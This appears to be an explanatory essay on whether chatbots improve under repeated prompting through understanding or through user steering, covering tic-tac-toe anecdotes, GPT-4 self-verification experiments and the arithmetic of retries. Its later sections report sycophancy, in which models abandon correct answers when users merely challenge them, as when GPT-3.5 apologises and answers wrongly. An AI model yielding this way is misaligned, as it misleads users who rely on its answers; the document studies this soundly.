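# Do chatbots improve under repeated prompting because they understand, or because the user shapes the answer?

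## The argument that the user does the work

A chatbot is a computer program that answers written messages in ordinary language. Widely used chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on large language models, which have learned from very large amounts of text to continue a given text piece by piece. *Reprompting* means sending another message after an unsatisfactory answer to get a better one. People often do this when an answer is wrong or vague, and the next answer may be better. *Steering* is reprompting by a user who already has some idea of what the answer should be.

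Some critics think the user's steering explains most of the improvement. They say the chatbot produces guesses, and the user rejects the bad ones, nudges the rest, and credits the chatbot when an acceptable answer appears. If they are right, many reports of what chatbots can do actually describe their users' work.

### Rotated tic-tac-toe

In August 2025 the economist Gary Smith told ChatGPT, which had just moved to the model GPT-5, that he had invented a new game: tic-tac-toe with the board turned 90 degrees to the right before play. The rotation doesn't change the game, because an empty three-by-three grid looks the same after a quarter turn and each of the eight winning lines lands on another winning line. Smith asked whether the rotation would make the game harder for people, and then which of three rotations would confuse them most. GPT-5 ranked a turn to the right as the most confusing,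 followed by a turn to the left and then a half turn, for reasons that included the direction in which people read. Smith published the conversation in Mind Matters' *ChatGPT-5 Tries Out “Rotated” Tic-Tac-Toe. You Be the Judge…* (2025), and the statistician Andrew Gelman shared the story on his blog.

In the transcript, before any talk of ranking, GPT-5 had already written that the rotation "doesn't change the set of possible wins", and a little later that for a perfect player the two games are identical. It was wrong about people, describing at length how they would struggle with a board that looks exactly as it did before. Smith's questions encouraged this mistake, since asking GPT-5 to rank three rotations by how confusing they are assumes that they differ. So the user shaped the answer here too, but made it worse. In a follow-up, Mind Matters' *What Kind of a “PhD-level Expert” Is ChatGPT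 5.0?* (2025), Smith wrote that he had not cherry-picked, because he had tried three test questions and reported all three. That addresses the concern about selection but not the concern about leading questions.

Gelman's readers argued about the example in the comments. One wrote that to get better performance from a chatbot you have to keep "shaping its responses until it produces something you deem reasonable". The commenter had seen the same thing in office hours, where you can coax a student to the right answer without teaching them anything that would generalise. Another replied that psychics work this way, getting the client to supply the information and then taking credit for it.

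Other readers had also tried the question. One of them got a first reply from Claude Opus 4.1 that the rotation gives exactly the same game, and a first reply from Gemini 2.5 Pro that expressed mock awe at rows that were now vertical. These replies don't fit the picture of a user who has to keep prompting, but this reader had opened by saying that the game was just like ordinary tic-tac-toe, which is more help than Smith gave. There was also a suspicion in the thread that Smith had reached one of the weaker models behind the GPT-5 name. This is plausible, since Ethan Mollick, whom the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted that month, complained that a question to "GPT-5" sometimes went to the best AI available and sometimes to one of the worst.

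In a comment reproduced in *LLMs are challenged by tic-tac-toe* (2025), Bob Carpenter objected to another part of Smith's case, the maxim that a chatbot is useless to people who know the answer and untrustworthy for people who don't. Carpenter can never remember the commands for formatting a graph, but he can tell whether the code a chatbot gives him is correct, because checking an answer is easier than producing one.

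All of these are anecdotes from blog comments. People ran the question once or twice, worded it differently, and chose what to post. An earlier round of the same argument, under Gelman's post *AI can solve math olympiad problems but flunks tic-tac-toe*, suggests how little one can conclude from a single transcript. Two readers gave the puzzle to the same model, OpenAI's o3-mini. One got a reply saying that tic-tac-toe is unchanged under rotations and reflections and naming the symmetry group. (This reader had standing instructions in place, including one to ask clarifying questions.) The other, Nathan Brixius, got the model to recognize the equivalence only through an exchange much like office hours. He asked whether the two games weren't the same, and o3-mini replied that they differed. He then asked for a combination that would win in one game and not in the other. The model worked through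 the cases correctly and acknowledged that the games were "essentially identical", but kept replying that they would feel different to play.

### What happens when a user writes again

The comparison with a student assumes that learning could take place inside the system, so it helps to know what changes there between one answer and the next.

A *prompt* is the text that a user sends. The *context* is everything the model is given before it replies: the new prompt, the conversation so far, any attached documents, and usually some instructions from whoever runs the service. The *weights* are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training has fixed and that determine how the model responds to a given context. To write a reply, the model uses the context and the weights to calculate how probable each possible next piece of text is, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats.

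Suppose a user asks about the rotated board, gets nonsense, and writes "Are you sure?" The service gives the model the original question, the nonsense and the three new words as a single text. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each such request as "independent and stateless", so the model has the earlier messages only because someone supplies them again. Anthropic's *Context windows* also describes each turn as taking in all the previous history plus the current message, and it likens the context to a working memory, separate from the data used in training. The model produces the second answer with the same weights as the first, but from a different text. The answer may also differ by chance, because models usually pick each piece of text with some randomness, and the same question asked twice can get two answers.

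The model's own bad answer is now part of its input. One of Gelman's readers found that a conversation that starts with nonsense tends to continue that way, and that starting a new one works better. The model can also add useful material to the context. A *reasoning model*, trained to work through a problem at length before it answers, may write pages of working, and on Anthropic's recent models that working stays in the context for later turns by default. By the third message, the model may have written most of the text. So if the context made the answer better, it doesn't follow that the user did.

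None of this changes the model's weights, and neither do the memory features that many chatbots now have. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that Claude stores information about a user in a separate database and looks it up when needed. Developers usually train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and release it, and people then use the frozen version for months, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*. There are exceptions in experiments, but not in ordinary conversations with a chatbot. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Liu (2026) gave an open model access to its own weights and its graded answers, and the model made an edit that raised its accuracy by 6.6 points on problems it had not seen.

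### Kambhampati's three questions

The blog commenters were restating, probably without knowing it, an argument that Subbarao Kambhampati had made two years earlier. Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, works on automated planning, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. In a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, he described his group's tests of language models on problems such as Blocks World, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks into a required pattern. GPT-4 got about 30% right. When the group disguised the names of the actions and objects, its performance collapsed, while ordinary planning programs still solved the problems. Kambhampati concluded that GPT-4 was retrieving something like plans from its training data rather than planning.

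Could a model plan with a little help, then? Other researchers had reported that it could. Kambhampati's reply was that such a report means little until one knows three things:

- Does a person write the further prompts, or does a program?
- Who certifies that the final answer is correct?
- Do the prompts add knowledge about the problem, or do they only urge the model to try again?

Who writes the prompts matters because a person adapts to each answer, perhaps without noticing, whereas anyone can inspect a program to see what its prompts give away. Who certifies the answer matters because the certifier decides when to stop. A user who rejects four wrong plans and accepts the fifth has contributed something, even if every message was just "no". Prompts also differ greatly in content. A *verdict* indicates only whether an answer is right or wrong, while a *hint* gives the model some information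 about where the error is or how to fix it. A hint that gives away most or all of the answer is a *leak*.

Kambhampati thought the usual arrangement, in which a knowledgeable person writes the prompts, was highly susceptible to the Clever Hans effect, where a questioner who knows the answer unknowingly supplies cues. The model guesses while the person steers it, and the credit and blame for the result belong "squarely" to the person. He also said it was unclear how useful the method is to someone who can't check the answer. He preferred to have a *verifier* write the prompts and certify the result, in his case a planning program that can check any plan.

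"Squarely" seems too strong. On the three questions about Brixius's session, the same person wrote the prompts and judged the answers, and one prompt (aren't the games the same?) plainly gave the answer away. Yet o3-mini rejected that suggestion and agreed only after Brixius asked for a case that would tell the games apart. That request supplied a method but not the result, and the model did the checking. Brixius deserves some of the credit but not all of it, and we can't determine the proportions from one transcript.

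*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024), a revised version of the column, kept the three questions and the conclusion, but the results behind that conclusion are now out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new planning tasks, some with hundreds of blocks. Each prompt contained the task, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common pitfalls. No user steered the models, and a program checked their plans. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner. It still solved 231 when every name was replaced by a random string, a test that GPT-4 had failed. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that the smaller Gemini 3 Flash averages about 97% unaided on four sets of problems from PlanBench,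 the benchmark that Kambhampati's own group built.

Kambhampati does not deny that the newer models work. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), he still held that they work by "approximate retrieval", which is somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. His three questions apply to any claim that a model reached the right answer with help, whether or not he is right about how the models work and whatever GPT-4 scored.

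### Three claims and a working definition

The argument that the user does the work bundles together three claims, and each could be true while the others are false:

- Models improve only when somebody reprompts them.
- The improvement comes from the user.
- Nothing carries over to new problems.

The claim that models improve only under reprompting is false as a general statement. It is easy to test by scoring only first answers. Of the 360 tasks that Corrêa and colleagues set, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205, without any follow-up prompts. It is still unclear what happens when the first answer is bad.

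Testing whether the improvement comes from the user requires comparing conversations in which the second message contains real information with conversations in which it contains none. The difference in improvement between the two sets measures how much the information helped. Any improvement without new information must have some other source, such as a second random sample that happens to be better or the model correcting its own error on a second pass.

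The claim that nothing carries over is about *transfer*, meaning better performance on a new problem as a result of help on an earlier one. Between separate conversations, the claim is true of ordinary chatbots almost by construction, because their weights don't change and only stored notes can carry over. That alone doesn't show a lack of understanding, since a student who already knew the material would also learn nothing from office hours. Within a single conversation, the earlier correction is still in the context and could help with the next problem, but experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

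All three raise the question of understanding, which has to be defined before an experiment can test it. Here it means continuing to succeed after the helper stops helping and the problem changes. The problem has to change because a model may have seen the original answer before. Gelman's *Retroactively Validated Hype*, from January 2026, includes a chess puzzle similar to the tic-tac-toe one. Knights and bishops trade starting squares and moves, and then a sculptor recarves each to look like the other, which restores ordinary chess. OpenAI's o1 spent 28 seconds on this and produced 1,406 words of strategy. Readers reported that newer models caught the trick, but one reader pointed out that the puzzle was by then on the internet, so a model could have found the solution there.

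Changing a problem thoroughly is hard. Even with random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of task in Corrêa and colleagues' set from their structure alone. On the four kinds it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total than it had with the real names, so recognition can't fully explain its success. Understanding in this sense is a matter of degree, measured by how much a problem can change before the model can no longer solve it.

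Philosophers would object that the definition leaves out whether the words mean anything to the system that produces them. By Smith's similar standard, a chatbot fails because it doesn't know how words relate to the real world. John Searle meant his 1980 Chinese room argument to show that a program could give all the right answers and still not meet that standard. The definition also leaves out conscious experience, and it considers results, whereas many philosophers would want to examine how the system reached them. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta Magazine that "you want the right answer for the right reason", and a system with enough shortcuts might pass every variation of a problem that a tester thinks of. The definition can also wrongly rule out understanding. In Gelman's comparison, a student bluffs through an essay question and gives an empty answer, although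 the student is an intelligent person who isn't thinking at that moment.

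## Trying again until an answer is accepted

A user who can only recognise a right answer can still get far better results from a chatbot than its first answers, by rejecting wrong answers and asking again until a right one appears. This is *selection*, and it works even if the model never improves from one try to the next, just as someone can get a six by rerolling a die until one comes up.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

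Suppose a model answers a certain problem correctly with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. All of k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one right answer is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.3, the chance of at least one success is 30% for one try, 66% for three, 83% for five and 97% for ten. Tries within one conversation aren't independent, because the model reads its earlier answers before writing the next one. Asking the model the same question in several new conversations comes closer to independence.

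Problems also differ in difficulty. For a set of n problems, one has to work out the chance for each problem from its own p and then take the average:

(1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

For more than one try, this average is always lower than the figure for equally difficult problems with the same average p, and it can be much lower. Take 100 problems on which a model gets 30% of its first answers right. If every problem has p = 0.3, ten tries each will solve about 97 of them. If the model always solves 30 of the problems and never solves the other 70, it will solve 30 however many tries it gets. Real sets of problems fall somewhere in between. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports 10,000 samples for each of a set of maths problems, and on many of them correct answers appeared, but only rarely.

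### A judge who makes mistakes

So far the user has recognised right answers without fail. Suppose instead that the user always accepts a right answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability f. On each try, the user accepts a right answer with probability p and a wrong one with probability (1 − p)f. Otherwise the user rejects the answer and the process starts again. The chance that the answer the user finally accepts is right is therefore

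p / (p + (1 − p)f)

For p = 0.3:

| Chance of accepting a wrong answer (f) | Accuracy of the accepted answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 46% |
| 1 | 30% |

Each of the model's answers has odds of 3 to 7 of being right, and the user's selection multiplies those odds by 1/f. A user with f = 0.1 therefore ends up with odds of 30 to 7. A user who accepts anything gets 3 to 7, the same odds as the first answer, so the whole gain comes from the user's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

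Real users sometimes reject right answers too. If they accept a right answer with probability t, retrying multiplies the odds that the accepted answer is right by t/f instead of 1/f. Strictness by itself only makes the process take longer, provided the user is stricter with wrong answers than with right ones. If t equals f, retrying does not improve the odds.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this arithmetic with language models as the judges. They used the same 12 models as solvers and judges, paired solvers with judges, and let each solver retry up to ten times until its judge accepted an answer. A single round of judging was enough to predict how much each pair would gain, and the prediction became more accurate as they raised the number of tries from three to ten.

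Unequal difficulty changes the result here too. On a problem the model never solves, a user who keeps trying until satisfied will always end up with a wrong answer, unless f is exactly zero. With the 30 problems the model always solves and the 70 it never solves, the user with f = 0.1 gets 30% right instead of 81%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a version of this in programming. Models wrote programs until one passed a short set of tests, and the researchers then ran a longer, hidden set to find which accepted programs were wrong. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy tasks early and an accepted program was more likely to be wrong on the hard tasks that remained. When the researchers assumed that a wrong program did four times as much harm as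 a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared. By the same reasoning, a chatbot answer that a user accepts on the twelfth try deserves more suspicion than one accepted on the first.

### Graph colouring with GPT-4

Besides giving the user more answers to select from, reprompting could help the model find its mistake. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) reports an experiment that separates these two effects.

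The researchers tested GPT-4 on graph colouring. A graph is a set of points (vertices), some of which are joined by lines (edges). The task is to colour every vertex, using no more than a stated number of colours, so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. The researchers generated 100 random graphs with 10 to 17 vertices and an average of 24 edges. GPT-4's first answer was right for 16 of them.

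They then allowed up to 15 reprompts per graph. In one arrangement, GPT-4 judged its own colourings through a separate prompt, and its criticism went into the next message. In the others, a short program that could not make mistakes checked the colourings, and the feedback to GPT-4 contained only a verdict, the first error, or every error. For comparison, the researchers also drew 15 separate answers to the original question, with no feedback, and used the program to pick out any that were correct.

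When the program judged the answers, accuracy rose to about 40%, and the amount of information in the messages made no significant difference. The 15 separate samples also reached 40%. Accuracy fell to 1% when GPT-4 judged its own answers.

A longer version, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025), gives slightly different figures for graph colouring and adds three other kinds of problem. These are Blocks World, Blocks World with disguised names, and the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The table shows how many of 100 problems GPT-4 solved in each arrangement.

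| | First answer | GPT-4 as judge | Program: verdict only | Program: first error | Program: all errors | 15 samples | 25 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Blocks World | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Disguised Blocks World | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

Performance collapsed under self-checking in 2023 even though GPT-4 produced a correct colouring at some point in 40 of the 100 conversations. As judge, it recognised none of them. In 39 it objected to edges that did not exist and went on to give a wrong answer. The other correct colouring came after the last permitted reprompt, so it was never judged. In a separate test on 500 colourings, GPT-4 accepted 5 of the 118 correct ones and 25 of the 382 incorrect ones, so t was about 4% and f about 6.5%. A colouring it accepted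 from this set was therefore somewhat less likely to be correct than one picked at random.

GPT-4 did act on the messages, but it changed the edge they named without regard to the rest of the graph. When the program named the first error, GPT-4 recoloured that edge 94% of the time. The researchers then named a correctly coloured edge as an error, and GPT-4 changed that 94% of the time too.

For graph colouring, detailed criticism helped no more than a bare "no", and repeated "no"s in one conversation helped no more than a set of fresh attempts. The critics are therefore right that the gain from 16% to 40% depended on something outside the model that could recognise a right answer, which is why Kambhampati wants to know who certifies the result.

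The Blocks World results in the table don't fit the finding. GPT-4 solved 60 problems when told only whether its answer was right and 87 when the program named the first error, although Stechly and colleagues write that the amount of feedback made "very little difference". Selection alone can't explain the 87, since taking 25 separate samples solved only 72. Self-checking also helped, raising the score from 40 to 55.

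### Why fifteen tries reached only 40%

If GPT-4 had a 16% chance on every graph, 15 independent tries would solve 1 − 0.84^15 of them, or about 93%. They actually solved 40%. The simplest pattern that fits both numbers is that GPT-4 had a 40% chance per try on 40 of the 100 graphs and no chance on the other 60. It would then average 16% per try and solve nearly all of the 40 within 15 tries. The real pattern must be less tidy, since 25 tries solved 44 graphs. But more than half of the graphs were too hard for GPT-4 to solve in as many tries as a user would have patience for, even if the user rejected every wrong answer.

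The 16% comes from answers at temperature 0, but the 15 samples come from answers at temperature 1. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each piece of text, and at 0 the model gives almost the same answer every time. More randomness may have made each try worse, in which case 16% is the wrong number for the calculation.

The 93% isn't exact, but the results still show that some graphs were much harder for GPT-4 than others. If all the graphs were equally difficult, the chance of success per try would have to be about 3.3% to reach 40% in 15 tries. Five tries would then solve about 16% of the graphs, and 25 tries about 57%. Five tries actually solved close to 40%, and 25 tries solved only 44%.

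The reprompted conversations ran at temperature 0, where repeating a question would mostly have produced the same answer. This suggests that a bare verdict such as "this is not correct" produced a different guess just by changing the context.

### Producing an answer and checking one

Checking a colouring is easy, since a typical graph in this set requires comparing the colours at the two ends of only about 24 edges. Finding a colouring can take a long search, because 14 vertices and three colours allow about 4.8 million combinations. Nobody knows a method that is fast on every large graph when there are three or more colours. Computer scientists call graph colouring NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

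Many researchers had assumed that language models would share this asymmetry, so that a model too weak to find an answer directly could still reach it by criticising its own attempts. Stechly and colleagues doubted this from the start. They argued that if a model does something like retrieval, the amount of calculation a task requires shouldn't affect how well the model does it.

The results fit that explanation, but the prompts suggest a simpler one. The solving prompt told GPT-4 to list the colours and provide nothing else. The checking prompt told it to give a fixed phrase if the colouring was right and otherwise to name the bad edges. Neither prompt asked GPT-4 to go through the edges in writing, as most people would if they had 24 to check. The experiment shows that GPT-4 couldn't check a colouring without written working, but not how well it could have checked one with it.

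The subject also affects how much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one. Lu and colleagues found that model judges helped most with Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics. They helped less with questions of fact, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points to research in which models were better at producing answers than at checking them. The subject matters for users too. Bob Carpenter can run the graph-formatting code a chatbot gives him and look at the result, but someone who asks for the date of an obscure treaty has no similar test and will probably accept a wrong date as readily as the right one. In that case f is close to 1 and retrying doesn't help.

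### Reasoning models on similar problems

Reasoning models are much better at colouring graphs. In *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) gave several of them 500 graphs with eight vertices and four colours, five times each, and asked whether a colouring was possible and, if so, what it was. They did not reprompt the models. OpenAI's o3-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini, both at their highest effort setting, made no mistakes in 2,500 answers each. When the same problems were about friends who refuse to wear the same colour of shirt, o3-mini made two mistakes and Grok made five. On graphs with 12 vertices, six colours and around 50 edges, both models were wrong at most a few percent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse, getting more than 10% of the colourable eight-vertex graphs wrong.

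These graphs differ from the 2023 ones, and more colours can make a graph easier to colour. Even so, the result is far from the 40% that GPT-4 reached with 15 reprompts and a perfect judge.

Most of the remaining mistakes were claims that a colourable graph was impossible to colour, often because the model had invented an edge. Of 39 such mistakes by DeepSeek-R1 on the mathematical version, 33 would have been correct answers if the invented edges had existed. GPT-4 had invented edges in the same way when acting as a judge. But Heyman and Zylberberg also noticed many answers in which a model invented an edge and corrected the mistake before finishing.

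Results from 2026 depend heavily on the size of the problem and on whether the model may write code:

- Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle, one of them graph colouring. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and then dropped sharply past a certain size, often by more than 50%.
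- *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 97.8% for strong models on classical graph tasks of size 10 when they can use code, partly because they can call existing graph software.
- Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, set a much harder task. Models had to write a program that would solve every test case, including large ones, from a description that another model had rewritten to defeat a panel of code-writing models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 52.4% of the three-colour descriptions and on all of the two-colour ones, for which a fast method exists. Each model had one attempt per description.

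### Do models now check their own answers reliably?

Reasoning models do some of the retrying themselves. Lu and colleagues searched model outputs for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. One answer from a reasoning model can contain several abandoned attempts, so the first answer the user sees may already be one the model has selected over others.

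The same model is less useful as a judge of its finished work. Across the 21 models in this comparison, the gain from selection was smallest when a model judged its own answers. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers, perhaps because they had already discarded the mistakes they could recognise. GPT-4 had the opposite fault in 2023, when it rejected nearly everything. Judges from a different family of models did better, presumably because they miss different mistakes. The study covered open models of up to 72 billion parameters, so it doesn't settle how well the strongest models of 2026 check themselves.

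Training can make models better at judging their own answers. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a small Qwen2.5 model accepted 93% of its own right answers but also many wrong ones, and that it distinguished the two better after training that included self-checking. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) also reports that small models judge their own solutions much more accurately after training on that task.

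Harder material still calls for caution. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on using AI agents for research in economic theory, describes having OpenAI's Codex attack each proposed result. A person then had to sort through Codex's objections, some of which were not real errors. When Codex found nothing wrong, it meant only that those particular attacks had failed. If the model that proposed a result and the model that checked it shared a mistaken belief, the check would miss the mistake.

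Reasoning models therefore check their answers well enough to get small graphs right almost every time, but not reliably enough for a user to accept an answer just because the model says it has checked it.

### Guessing well

Defenders of the models reply that a judge can only choose among the answers the model produces. If a correct colouring turns up within 15 tries, they argue, the model must have been doing something better than guessing at random.

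With 15 tries per graph and the same perfect judge, a random guesser would have solved at most a few of the 100 graphs, whereas GPT-4 solved 40. A random colouring with c colours avoids a clash on any one edge with probability 1 − 1/c, so it avoids a clash on all m edges with probability of about (1 − 1/c)^m, an approximation that Utsho and colleagues use. For 24 edges, that is about 1 in 17,000 with three colours and 1 in 1,000 with four. The judge was necessary for GPT-4's improvement from 16 to 40, but it would have helped very little without a good source of guesses.

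The quality of the guesses matters even more when the judge is imperfect. In Stroebl and colleagues' programming experiments, a program that passed the short tests was more likely to be wrong if it came from a weaker model. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

So I would not say that the user does all the work, even when the model is only guessing.

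But beating chance is a low standard. Stechly and colleagues used a simple randomised procedure, which repeatedly colours a graph greedily, to get correct colourings for their checking test, and it succeeded on all 100 graphs. In the later paper they describe the model as an "idea generator", which seems fair for GPT-4 on this task. If understanding means continuing to succeed once the help stops, GPT-4 showed it on the 16 graphs it coloured at the first attempt, but not on the other 24 or so that it solved only with a judge. The newer reasoning models coloured their graphs without a judge.

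## Challenging an answer without adding information

In the experiments above, a program checked GPT-4's graph colourings and replied "no" when one was wrong. A user who writes "Are you sure?", "Try again" or "Improve this" may not have checked the answer, and might write the same thing whether it was right or wrong. Such a message adds no information about the problem, but it can still change the answer. The model may go over its work and find a mistake, or it may drop a correct answer because the user seems unhappy with it.

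### When a challenge raises accuracy

Suppose a model gets a share *x* of a set of questions right, and the user then challenges every answer in the same words. Let *a* be the chance that the challenge turns a right answer wrong, and *b* the chance that it turns a wrong answer right. Accuracy after the challenge is

x(1 − a) + (1 − x)b

The challenge loses xa and gains (1 − x)b, so accuracy rises only when

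x < b / (a + b)

If *x* = 0.8, *a* = 0.15 and *b* = 0.3, the model is twice as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but it starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones. Out of 100 questions, it spoils 12 of its 80 right answers and repairs 6 of its 20 wrong ones, so accuracy falls to 74%. With these values of *a* and *b*, challenging the model raises accuracy only if its initial accuracy is below 0.3/0.45, or about 67%.

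If a user instead challenges only the wrong answers, the model still makes the 6 repairs but no longer loses the 12 right answers, and accuracy rises to 86%. Both users send the same words to the same model. The 12-point difference comes from the second user's knowledge of which answers are wrong, which the user conveys by choosing when to object. Anyone who reads only the transcripts of the challenged answers will see a model that seems to correct itself after a neutral prompt.

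Users can benefit from challenging answers without being certain which ones are wrong. With these numbers, challenging produces a net gain for anyone who is more than twice as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one, since the potential loss of 12 points is twice the potential gain of 6.

If the user keeps challenging every answer and the two chances stay the same, accuracy keeps falling, to 70.7% and then 68.9%, and settles at b/(a + b), the 67% break-even point. The accuracy of a model that started below 67% would rise towards it.

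Some of *b* may be luck. On a multiple-choice question with five options, a model that drops a wrong answer and picks one of the other four at random will be right a quarter of the time. Correcting some wrong answers is therefore not enough to show that a model has reconsidered anything.

### Asking "Are you sure?" repeatedly

An early experiment suggests that the wording of a challenge matters even when it carries no information about the question. Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness*, gave GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions from a set of 817 built around common misconceptions. Asking "Are you sure?" once cut its accuracy from about 70% to about 45%. GPT-3.5 began every reply to the challenge with an apology, even when its first answer had been correct. In one exchange it first answered that Canada is independent, then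 apologised and answered that Canada is part of the United Kingdom.

The researchers then repeated the original question word for word instead of asking "Are you sure?" Apologies fell to 44% of replies, and accuracy rose over ten rounds from 69.1% to 74.2%. The repeated question gave GPT-3.5 no more information about Canada than "Are you sure?" did, but it implied less strongly that the user thought the answer was wrong.

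*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) reports that models newer than GPT-3.5 also lost accuracy when challenged repeatedly. The researchers gave 2,985 multiple-choice maths problems to GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and after each first answer they sent "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" nine times in a row. They fitted the two-state model above by estimating *a* and *b* from 80% of the questions, then used it to predict accuracy on the rest. For "Think again", the prediction for the tenth answer was off by 0.4 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 points for Gemini.

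"You are wrong" reduced GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy from 31.5% to a low of 19.1%, and Gemini's from 41.0% to 29.1%. "Are you sure?" reduced each model's accuracy by about 5 points. As a control, the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 500 of the questions without challenging its answers. Its accuracy changed by less than 3 points, so the length of the conversation doesn't explain the losses.

The fitted model's estimate of long-run accuracy needs more caution. For Gemini under "Are you sure?", the estimate is 25.8%, although accuracy never fell below 36.4% in the ten answers the researchers observed. The lower figure depends on *a* and *b* staying the same over many more rounds.

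On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, repeated challenges raised GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy from about 10% to about 12%. The inequality predicts this, because a model that is nearly always wrong has few correct answers to lose. He and colleagues showed that random switching between options could also raise accuracy.

These runs are seriously limited as evidence of how well models reconsider their answers, because the two models had to reply with a single letter and couldn't write out any working when challenged. In smaller runs, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o reasoned step by step, and each challenge came with a reworded version of the question. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on the maths problems still fell from 80.4% to 50.0% after five rounds of "You are wrong". GPT-4o's accuracy on exam questions from many subjects fell only from 89.5% to 84.1%.

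### Sycophancy

Researchers use *sycophancy* to mean a model's tendency to move toward what the user seems to believe or want. Asking "Are you sure?" hints that the user thinks the answer is wrong. Researchers commonly measure sycophancy by counting how often a model changes its answer under pressure, but this count combines changes from wrong to right with changes from right to wrong.

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) challenged the answers of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to maths and medical questions, and counted changes to a right answer separately from changes to a wrong one. The models changed between right and wrong in 58.19% of cases, moving to the right answer in 43.52% and to a wrong one in 14.66%, so about three quarters of the changes were improvements. *FIGS* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark, objects that calling both kinds of change sycophancy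 fails to distinguish a model that yields to empty pressure from one that accepts a valid correction.

These figures are shares of all cases, not of the right or the wrong first answers, so they aren't values of *a* and *b*. The rebuttals also proposed an answer, so the model may have taken its answer from the user in some of the 43.52% of cases.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, come closer to measuring the two chances. They gave eight small open models trivia questions from a pool of 568 and answered each reply with an objection. Some objections only expressed doubt, while others appealed to an expert, to the user's disappointment or to what other people thought. They wrote the objections in advance for use with any question, so none could supply the right answer. The last column of the table shows the break-even formula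 applied to their results.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Right to wrong (a) | Wrong to right (b) | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5) | 17.9% | 3.6% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 31.0% | 7.9% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 23.7% | 13.3% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 18.3% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 (14) | 15.1% | 22.9% | 60% |
| Llama 3.2 (1) | 34.6% | 9.7% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 44.2% | 17.8% | 29% |
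| Llama 3.1 (8) | 31.9% | 33.3% | 51% |

Before collecting data, Aamir and Bin Adil predicted that *a* would exceed *b* at every model size. They were wrong about the largest models, and they conclude that asking a model to double-check itself is "roughly neutral" for models with about 7 billion parameters or more.

That conclusion is too generous. If a challenge is as likely to spoil a right answer as to repair a wrong one, accuracy stays the same only for a model that starts out right half the time. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model got at least 345 of the 568 questions right, or 61%, so by the formula, challenging all its answers would still lower its accuracy by three or four percentage points. The true drop may be larger, because the wrong answers in this experiment came only from questions on which a text-matching filter had already found the correct answer in the model's reply,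 and such near misses are probably easier to repair than ordinary mistakes.

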